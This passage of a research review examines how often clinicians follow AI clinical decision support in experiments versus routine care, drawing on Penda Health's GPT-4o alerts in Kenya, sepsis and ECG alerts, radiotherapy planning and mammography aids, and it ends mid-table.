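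For example, two hypothetical nudges could each produce an average gain of 7.6 points in the trial. One raises scores by 15.2 points on cases with wrong advice and has no effect on the rest. The other raises scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowers them by 4.8 on cases with right advice. In a hospital where 10% of recommendations were wrong, the first nudge would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, but the second would lower it by about 2.3. The trial is good evidence that such a nudge can help when errors are common, but it can't yet support a forecast for a more accurate tool.

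The traffic light is also AI advice, and its accuracy depends on the models behind it. Other LLMs may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than mistakes an LLM makes by itself, because similar models might share those mistakes. Because the physicians saw both parts of the nudge together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

### When the interface changes

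The experiments provide much better evidence that presentation can change overall reliance than that it can improve judgement:

| Change in presentation | Effect with right or unbiased advice | Effect with wrong or biased advice | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a heatmap (Jabbour and colleagues) | Slightly higher accuracy | Slightly higher accuracy, not significant | Little effect |
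| Adding an LLM explanation, lay users (Xu and colleagues) | Larger gain | Larger loss | More reliance |
| Showing the AI first (Fogliato and colleagues) | Slightly higher accuracy | Slightly lower accuracy | More reliance |
| Flag instead of instruction, clinicians (Adam and colleagues) | Weaker influence | No detectable influence | Less reliance, perhaps better judgement |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Better scores, cause unclear |

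A trial's follow rate therefore depends on the interface as well as on the model and the clinicians. If Fogliato and colleagues' result holds for doctors, experiments that measure RAIR and RSR by asking for an answer before showing the advice will tend to understate reliance on tools that show their advice immediately.

Even a finding that one design works better than another may not hold for different users. LLM explanations produced the largest overall gain among Xu and colleagues' lay users and the smallest among their physicians. The two groups did different tasks, and the differences between designs among physicians could be due to chance, but a manufacturer that tested its screens on the public would have had no reason to expect the reversal.

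An LLM can present its advice differently even when nobody redesigns the interface. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case. In 10% of second-opinion cases, it also left out the comparison between its reasoning and the physician's that the researchers had designed it to show. A model update could change the tone, length and order of its answers without changing the screen layout. The more a hospital's version differs from the one in the trial, especially in when the advice appears and how strongly it is worded, the less well the trial's follow rate can predict routine use.

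## How often do clinicians follow AI suggestions in everyday care?

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians saw the AI's advice for every case. In a busy clinic, they may never open it or may see it only after the patient has left. The measured rate at which clinicians follow AI advice in everyday care therefore depends on both whether they saw the advice and how they responded to it.

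The fullest record comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship, rather than a doctor. Researchers have studied two versions of Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult. Clinicians had to ask for advice from the first version, while the second checked their work automatically.

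### Version 1: advice on request

Penda introduced the first version of its AI tool in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of feedback, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then commented on the case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the tool in about 60% of visits.

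Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found lower overall use in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over its first eight months, as use rose from 4% to 47%. The 60% probably describes a later period or a narrower set of visits. Use also varied by clinic. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used the tool in 81% of consultations at one clinic and 41% at another in September 2024.

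Asking for advice often made no apparent difference. For the same safety study, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which the clinician had requested the longest type of feedback. The panel saw no change that it could attribute to the AI in 62% of them, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. Poor advice can't explain much of this, because the panel judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. But these consultations may not be typical. Most clinicians preferred a shorter summary, and some told Obong'o and colleagues that they asked only about complex cases.

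In the safety study, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115) and 22% of the beneficial ones, but the two figures aren't comparable. Beneficial advice counted as adopted only if the clinician changed something. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious harmful cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then carried on as planned would count as having adopted harmful advice. The 58% therefore includes some cases where the clinician had already made the same choice, and harmful advice probably changed decisions less often than that.

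The evidence that clinicians rely too little on AI is stronger. In 362 of the 1,469 consultations, clinicians kept a risky plan even though the AI had given helpful advice about it.

### Version 2: green, yellow and red alerts

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever a clinician finished a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moved on, the software sent the notes to GPT-4o. The reply contained a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

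- **Green** meant no concern and appeared as a tick.
- **Yellow** meant a moderate concern and appeared as a bell, which the clinician could open or ignore.
- **Red** meant a possible safety problem, such as missing vital signs or an unnecessary antibiotic. It opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians could still leave the plan unchanged after acknowledging a red alert. If they changed the record, the AI checked it again and might return yellow or green.

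Korom and colleagues studied the rollout from late January to mid-April 2025, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to the alerts. For the rest, the AI ran with its output hidden. The researchers could therefore count the visits "left in red" in both groups. A visit was left in red if the AI's last check of any part of the record was red.

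| Share of visits | Clinicians who saw the alerts | Colleagues who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |
| First check red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| First check red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |

At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues who could not. This concerned Penda's managers, who had reviewed the red alerts and thought they were generally good. In March they began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and Penda told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20%.

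Coaching probably explains only part of the improvement. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in February, they found that feedback often arrived too late, so they rebuilt the system to respond in under three seconds on average. Some early alerts stayed red because clinicians didn't see them. In one case, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

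The hidden alerts also show that some problems disappear without any advice, presumably because the clinician completes the notes. Among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, the first check was red in 45–50% of visits and the last in 40%, so roughly 11–20% of the initial reds cleared without an alert being shown. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, about 43% (15 of every 35) cleared by the end of the study. A follow rate of 43% would therefore overstate the alerts' influence. These estimates are rough because they assume that no visit turned red after the first check, which can happen.

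Clinicians also varied widely around the average. Among those best at resolving alerts (the 10th percentile), the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the share rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged.

### Did the alerts reduce errors?

The left-in-red rate has a weakness as a measure of care because the same AI gave the advice and judged whether the clinician had resolved the problem. A clinician might learn to write notes that pass the AI's check without treating patients any differently. Korom and colleagues therefore had 108 physicians rate 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

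From March onwards, clinicians with the alerts made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the alerts, compared with about 57% without them. In February, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance. The effect probably grew, although the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

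The physicians' ratings also support the AI's colour coding. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the AI's final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Ignoring a red alert was therefore usually unwise, although many visits that ended with green also had treatment errors.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The physicians rated written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

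### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The follow rate is about 20% if only full adherence counts and about 77% if partial adherence counts too. Both figures are closer to a switch rate than to an ordinary follow rate, because a red alert appeared only when the AI flagged a possible problem in the record.

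Following only part of an AI's advice can be good practice. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, some clinicians accepted one part of the advice and had sensible reasons for rejecting another. But Penda's reviewers judged only 28% of clinicians' responses to red-alert advice justified, although they rated 92% of that advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Even if every response they judged justified was a partial one, they disapproved of at least 289 of the 573 partial responses. Many clinicians seem to have left out advice they should have followed.

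The two studies measured adherence differently, so these percentages can't show whether it improved or worsened after the earlier study. The earlier study counted visits left in red, while the later one had experts compare the advice with the clinician's response. In both studies, clinicians with a working tool left a substantial share of its serious warnings at least partly unresolved.

### Better plans, similar outcomes

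In another set of record reviews, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high in the AI group as in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group had treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm within 14 days. The difference was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

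The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ratio favours the AI. The adjustment accounted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, while another contributed 90 AI patients and 585 controls. If more of the AI patients came from clinics where treatment failed more often, the raw comparison would have been biased against the AI.

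Plans can improve without a visible change in outcomes because most primary care patients have common conditions that clear up whatever the clinician does. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, making this point.

An invented example shows how much this dilutes the effect. Suppose a third of patients get a poor plan, and treatment fails in 3% of them and 1.5% of everyone else, or 2% overall. If an AI cuts the share of poor plans from 33% to 23%, the overall failure rate falls only to 1.85%. That is a large improvement in care, but it prevents just 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 130,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Agweyu and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a fall from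 2% to 1%.

The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They make a large effect in either direction unlikely, but don't show that the tool has no effect.

The written plans may also have improved more than the care itself. The reviewers judged what clinicians had written, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more complete notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group got antibiotics, and correct antibiotic use was similar in both groups. The trial can't separate this explanation from the first, and both may be partly true.

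### Other clinics and hospitals

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring reliance directly, at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, saw an LLM's feedback and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. At Penda, the safety study's reviewers saw changes to the treatment plan in 30% of the version 1 consultations they examined. The Nigerian health workers got feedback on every patient and had a set moment to reconsider. On-site physicians also assessed and treated the same patients, so the study's live setting was not quite ordinary care.

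In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied a virtual urgent care service at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Patients answered an AI system's questions in a chat before a video visit, and the system suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physicians' final decisions matched its suggestions in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%), with even a different dose counted as a mismatch.

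The 56.8% doesn't measure how much the physicians relied on the AI, because they had to scroll down to see its suggestions and nobody recorded whether they did. In principle, every match could have come from a physician who never looked. Some mismatches also had a good explanation, because the AI made its suggestions before the video visit, and the physician could learn something new during the visit.

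Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better than the physician's in 20.8% of visits and worse in 11.3%. This suggests that following the AI more often would have improved care, but the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which developed the system, funded the study, and its employees helped carry out the reviews.

### Sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis. The alert prompts staff to assess and treat the patient, but the AI's task is closer to diagnosis than to choosing a drug. In a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence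 in Intensive Care Medicine*. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that a study by Henry and colleagues linked prompt responses to patients getting antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

Following the alerts may have saved lives, but clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the patients they responded to fastest could have done better for other reasons. Those patients may have had clear signs of sepsis or been on better-staffed wards. The total of 590,000 also doesn't measure how often clinicians responded, because it counts everyone the system monitored, including patients who never triggered an alert.

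Staff responded far less to another sepsis alert, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. This low rate may not mean that staff relied on the model too little, because *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation in which only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. If the same was true at this health system, staff who acknowledged every correct alert and no others would have acknowledged about 12% of all alerts. The 13% rate doesn't show whether the alerts staff acknowledged were the correct ones.

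The same problem affects override rates, which researchers have long used to study simpler, rule-based alerts such as warnings about drug interactions. An override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. A high rate could mean that clinicians are ignoring dangers, or that the software keeps warning them about combinations they have good reason to prescribe. Researchers can't tell which without judging each alert. Penda's reviewers did so for their 1,000 red alerts, which makes the trial much more informative than an override rate alone.

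### AI-read electrocardiograms

In a Mayo Clinic trial, an AI examined electrocardiograms (ECGs) that primary care patients were having anyway. It looked for low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly, so this too is evidence about diagnosis. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that after a positive result, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. More emails followed if the clinician neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining. These reminders came weekly, both in the trial and in Rushlow and colleagues' related study, according to the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*. Uptake therefore partly reflects the reminders, since a clinician who follows the advice after the third email might not have done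 so in a hospital that sends only one.

The trial covered 120 care teams and 22,641 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that clinicians diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% of those in usual care. Overall use of echocardiograms did not differ significantly between the groups, but *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that clinicians directed the scans preferentially to patients with a positive AI result.

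A trial with 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, had a similar result. About 17% of patients in both groups had an echocardiogram, but clinicians with AI results newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients, compared with 1.1% for clinicians without them. Clinicians mostly responded to the alerts by asking a cardiologist for advice. Counting only extra scans would have given a follow rate close to zero, even though the alerts changed what clinicians did.

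### A share of what?

Much of the variation between these figures comes from their use of different denominators. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits, the AI shows an alert in 400 of them, and clinicians open 200 of the alerts and follow the advice in 120 cases.

| Denominator | Calculation | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12% |
| Alerts shown | 120 ÷ 400 | 30% |
| Alerts opened | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% |

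All three rates describe the same clinicians on the same day, but a change to the tool can move them in opposite directions. If the maker turns the alerts into pop-ups that nobody can miss, clinicians might open all 400 and follow 160. The share of visits in which they follow advice would rise from 12% to 16%, while the share of opened alerts that they follow would fall from 60% to 40%. The tool would have more influence, but readers who saw only the share of opened alerts would think it had less.

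The published rates have equally varied denominators:

| Setting | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Penda version 1 (Obong'o and colleagues) | 21.7% used the tool | All visits in the first eight months |
| Penda version 1 (safety study) | 38% changed the record | Reviewed consultations in which the clinician asked for advice |
| Penda version 2 (randomised trial) | 19.5% followed fully, 57.3% partly | Reviewed red alerts |
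| Nigerian clinics (Abaluck and colleagues) | More than half changed prescribing | All patients, each with LLM feedback |
| Cedars-Sinai (Zeltzer and colleagues) | 56.8% matched | Visits with AI advice, whether or not the physician saw it |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 13% acknowledged | All alerts at one health system |

Some of these rates can be recalculated over a larger set of visits. In the safety study, clinicians used version 1 in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. If 38% of those uses led to a change in the record, as in the reviewed sample, AI use led to a change in about 18% of all consultations. At Cedars-Sinai, the AI withheld its recommendations in another 133 visits because its confidence was too low. Counting those as visits without a match would lower the match rate from 56.8% to about 44%.

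For version 2, if 35% of visits produced a red alert, as at the end of Korom and colleagues' study, and clinicians responded as they did in the trial, they would fully follow a red alert in about 7% of all visits and at least partly follow one in about 27%. A clinic needs these lower figures to estimate how many patients the tool will affect. The share of opened alerts that clinicians follow is fairer for comparison with a vignette study, where every participant sees the advice, but it can't be calculated from the Cedars-Sinai or Epic figure.

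## Where trials and routine use can be compared, did the results match?

Very few researchers have studied how clinicians respond to the same AI tool both in a simulation and with patients awaiting treatment. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct comparison for treatment decisions, from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto.

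A radiotherapy plan sets out how the beams will deliver a dose to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Normally a specialist radiation therapist designs the plan and an oncologist approves it. The Toronto software was trained on the plans of 99 past patients. For a new patient, it finds the past patients with the most similar scans and creates a plan based on theirs.

### Prostate plans in simulation and on real patients

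For each patient, an oncologist compared a machine-generated plan with a therapist's, judged whether each was acceptable, and chose one. According to the hospital's own account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the oncologists did not know which plan was which and used the same criteria throughout. The first 50 patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. The next 50 were about to start, and the hospital would treat them with the chosen plan.

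The first two rows of the table come from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* The third comes from UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report of a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers.

| | 50 past patients | 50 patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist chose the machine's plan | 83% | 61% |
| Oncologist rated the machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
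| Oncologist chose the machine's plan when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

Oncologists chose the machine's plan 22 percentage points less often when the choice affected a patient. Hospital Healthcare reports a P value of 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a rough calculation from the two percentages giving a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 39 points. Even that interval is too narrow because it treats every choice as independent, although only seven oncologists took part in the first phase and nine in the second.

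The machine's plans don't seem to have got worse. Oncologists found nearly as many of them acceptable as before, and Berlin said the machine's plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases. McIntosh and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to a change in how the treating physicians perceived the plans. They warned that simulations may not capture how doctors decide when a patient's care is at stake.

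This is a plausible reading, but the study's design can't confirm it. The two phases had different patients and at least partly different oncologists. The oncologists also weren't told which plan came from the machine, so distrust of AI could have affected their choices only if they were guessing which one it was. They may well have been, since Berlin reported that they tended to attribute the plan they preferred to a human. Tom Purdie, another of the researchers, offered a different explanation in Borfitz's (2021) *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*. He said that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians went back to the kind they had used before. This can't fully explain the fall, which also occurred when the machine's plan was better.

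The percentages are closer to follow rates than to measures of reliance, because the oncologists chose between two unlabelled plans and never received a recommendation. The study did not compare patient outcomes.

The second phase, with real patients, was also research. The hospital later adopted the software, and in 2022 Berlin said that oncologists had since chosen the machine's plan for about 80% of more than 100 patients. If that figure is right, the simulation (83%) came closer to later routine use than the phase with real patients did (61%), which complicates the usual account of this study as a warning about simulations.

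The fall may therefore have been temporary, with doctors being cautious because their choices had only just begun to affect patients' care. But the match between 83% and 80% could easily be a coincidence. By 2022 the hospital had spent years getting staff comfortable with the software, and it was regularly sharing results with the oncologists and asking for their feedback. The 80% figure also comes from a conference talk, with no detail on whether the oncologists still chose blind. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch, which licensed the technology, although this commercial interest is unlikely to have led them to publicise the fall.

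### Other radiotherapy tools

The same hospital later tested machine plans for brain tumours. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) gave oncologists unlabelled plans for 61 patients awaiting treatment, usually two from humans and one from the machine. The machine's plans made up 34.5% of those on offer and 36.1% of those chosen, so the oncologists had no clear preference. The prostate study offered two plans, so a doctor with no preference would have picked the machine's plan half the time. The 61% in that study was therefore still a mild preference for the machine.

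Tsang and colleagues' study had no simulated phase, so it can't show whether preferences fell. Its blinded oncologists correctly picked out the machine's plan about half the time, compared with about 35% expected from random guessing. The difference could be chance (P = 0.084), but doctors who review such plans every week may learn to recognise the machine's style, which would weaken the blinding.

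At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, results for an AI that plans breast radiotherapy also looked worse in routine care, but for a different reason. In earlier tests, 90% to 95% of the AI's plans were clinically acceptable. In one of those tests, *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* (Kneepkens, Bakx and colleagues, 2022), four oncologists assessed plans for 20 patients. *Evaluation of a clinically introduced deep learning model for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues, 2023) followed the first 50 patients in routine care and found that only 37 of the AI's plans (74%) met all the hospital's dose goals without changes.

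Bakx and colleagues attribute the fall to the goals, which had become stricter since the tests. The clinic also used a newer model, trained on the same data. No one rejected a plan that met the goals, so the fall is weak evidence about clinicians' attitudes. Someone comparing only the headline percentages could easily mistake the fall for a repeat of the Toronto result.

Planners still adjusted 13 of the 37 AI plans that already met every goal, so only 24 of the 50 patients (48%) received the AI's plan unchanged. The adjustments slightly lowered the highest doses in the target area but did not change the average dose to the heart or lungs. They may be a mild form of under-reliance, which a study would have missed if it reported only how many plans were acceptable.

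The same hospital uses another AI for an earlier step, outlining the target area and nearby organs on a scan. *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model* (Bakx et al., 2024) compares its use in 60 routine patients with the same team's pilot study. This is the closest match between test and routine use in the treatment literature. Staff rated 93% of the AI's outlines in routine use as usable, at least as a starting point, compared with 92% in the pilot.

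The oncologists' opinion of the AI was almost the same in routine care as in the pilot, but it saved them less time. For patients who needed the most lymph node areas outlined, outlining by hand took about 46 minutes. Checking and correcting the AI's outlines took 17 minutes in the pilot but 31 minutes in routine care, so the time saved fell from 62% to 33%. More oncologists took part in routine care, and they could consult surgical reports and extra scans that the pilot had left out.

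The longest record of routine use is more encouraging. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (Van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI that plans proton therapy for throat cancer at a hospital in Groningen. Clinicians accepted 10 of 10 and 13 of 15 plans in two earlier tests, and all 78 plans over 28 months of routine use.

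This 100% reflects planners' work as well as the AI's, because a planner spent about two hours improving each plan before the review meeting. For four other patients with difficult anatomy, such as dental fillings, planners made the whole plan by hand instead of using the AI. If those four count as refusals, the rate falls to 95%, which is still no worse than in the tests.

Specialists disagree about how common the Toronto pattern is. In Cardenas, Harms and Wang's *Parallel/Opposed* (2026), a published debate on automated planning, Harms argues that in several studies, physicians' preference for AI plans fell between testing and adoption. One of these, the Eindhoven planning study, is weak support because the dose goals changed. Cardenas replies with a study by Hansen and colleagues in which clinicians, choosing blind for real patients, picked the automatic plan 29 times out of 30. That system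 was older and followed preset rules, but the result shows that preference does not always fall when the choice affects treatment.

### Do tests predict clinical performance without AI?

Some differences between clinicians' performance in studies and in the clinic would arise even without AI. Mammography is the best place to look for them, because screening programmes test their staff on stored images and also record how many cancers they find in routine work. Studies that compare the two measure diagnostic accuracy rather than reliance, because the staff have no AI advice to rely on.

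Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their results varied less from one radiologist to another there.

If that is typical, reader studies may exaggerate how much AI helps, because radiologists who make more mistakes in the laboratory than at work give the AI more mistakes to correct. The wider spread in the laboratory could also make differences between individual radiologists look larger than they are in practice.

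Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found closer agreement. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, Australia, reread sets of 200 mammograms that they had reported at work over the previous five years. Soh and colleagues compared the old and new decisions using Kendall's W, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly. W ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, depending on the test conditions. Agreement was lowest when readers could not see the women's earlier mammograms.

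These values indicate weaker agreement than they might suggest. W is about 0.5 when two sets of ratings are unrelated, so 0.72 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.44. But when five other experts read one set of images twice under identical conditions, their W was just 0.77. Most of the disagreement between clinic and test may therefore be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge a difficult image twice.

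Soh and colleagues also noticed that readers seemed to find more of the cancers in the test than they had at work, the opposite of Gur and colleagues' result. The choice of images could explain this. The researchers aimed to include, for each reader, ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that they had missed, which would fix their clinical detection rate at 50%. Because of regression to the mean, readers would probably have done better on a second attempt in either setting. Soh and colleagues add that, in two earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic, they had computer aids or extra images there that the test lacked.

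For a screening programme, identifying the weakest readers may matter more than exact agreement between test and practice. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared readers' scores on PERFORMS, the British test scheme, with their results at work. Readers who detected more cancers in the test also tended to detect more in practice. Readers with unusually poor test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened at work, compared with 7.9 for everyone else.

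This is evidence that clinicians' rank order on a test can carry over to their daily work. However, the gap is small, at seven cancers per 10,000 women. It is also a group average, so many individuals with poor test scores may have performed well at work.

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, by Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), reports that among 41 Australian readers, those who caught more of the cancers in a test later improved more at work (a correlation of 0.69). But the readers who improved had also raised more false alarms in the test, and scores for overall ability to tell cancers from normal images barely correlated with later improvement (0.07). These results suggest that such tests may partly measure how readily a reader calls an image suspicious, which is different from skill.

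### Detection aids whose early promise shrank

Older mammography software is the classic case of a tool that did well in early studies but disappointed in routine use. It used methods that predate modern AI to mark suspicious spots on the image. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey's study of 12,860 patients, radiologists read each mammogram first without the software and then with its marks. They detected 19.5% more cancers after seeing the marks.

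Such a design can count the extra cancers found with the software, but not those a radiologist misses because she expects the software to catch them. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined routine results from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

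Early problems with the software don't fully explain the disappointing result. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Neither study was randomised or recorded how radiologists responded to the software's individual marks. Both show that accuracy did not improve, but overreliance is only one possible reason.

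A more recent example is colonoscopy, where AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*. With the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.0% of patients, compared with 35.9% without it.

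Results in routine use have often looked weaker than those in trials. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found that computer-aided polyp detection did not improve colonoscopists' performance in a pragmatic implementation trial. Patel and colleagues (2024) pooled non-randomised studies of computer-aided detection for colorectal neoplasia and also found no clear benefit.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trials assigned patients to AI at random and most of the routine-use studies did not. If a clinic's patients or doctors changed around the time it started using the AI, those changes could hide a real benefit. As with mammography, the comparison covers only detection, not how often doctors followed the AI's boxes or how many patients later developed cancer.

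### Breast screening, where results held up better

Newer AI for breast screening has performed well in both a large trial and routine use. Among about 106,000 women in the MASAI trial, which took place in Sweden's screening programme, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*).

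*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which followed about 463,000 women in Germany's national screening programme. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The detection rate was about 18% higher with AI, compared with 29% higher in MASAI. Neither study found a large rise in the number of women called back for further tests.

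However, the two studies used AI products from different companies, and the products had different roles. In MASAI, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it highlighted suspicious areas. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI labelled some images as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. The German radiologists could also choose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the two groups of women.

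Together, MASAI and PRAIM show that two AI systems, each with its own workflow, increased cancer detection, but PRAIM doesn't confirm that MASAI's results would persist if the Swedish system spread to other clinics. The results may also match well partly because MASAI was already much closer to routine care than a reader study or a simulation. Its radiologists read the mammograms of real women in a working screening programme. Like the studies of older software, these two compare detection rates, and a match doesn't show that Swedish and German radiologists relied on AI to the same extent.

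### No study has followed individual reliance into practice

No published study appears to have measured how much the same individual clinicians rely on an AI both in an experiment and at work. The Toronto prostate study came closest, but its published results are for groups of oncologists, and the groups were not identical. Penda Health's records show that individual clinicians differed widely in how many red alerts they left unresolved, but no matching experiment exists for comparison.

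We therefore do not know whether the clinicians who defer most to AI in a trial also defer most in routine care. The British mammography results give some reason to expect that differences in skill carry over, at least weakly, but deference may be less stable. As a group, the Toronto oncologists chose the machine's plan in 83% of cases in the first phase, 61% in the second and, by Berlin's account, about 80% later. The quality of the machine's plans apparently changed little between the first two phases.

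## Why do clinicians behave differently in a study and in the clinic?

Oncologists in the Toronto prostate study chose the machine's plan less often once the choice affected real patients, although the plans were about as good as before. Several differences between a study and a clinic could explain such a gap, and each could raise or lower reliance.

| What differs in the clinic | How it could raise reliance | How it could lower reliance |
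|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer | Nearly every all-clear is right, so doctors stop questioning them | Most alarms are false, so doctors discount them |
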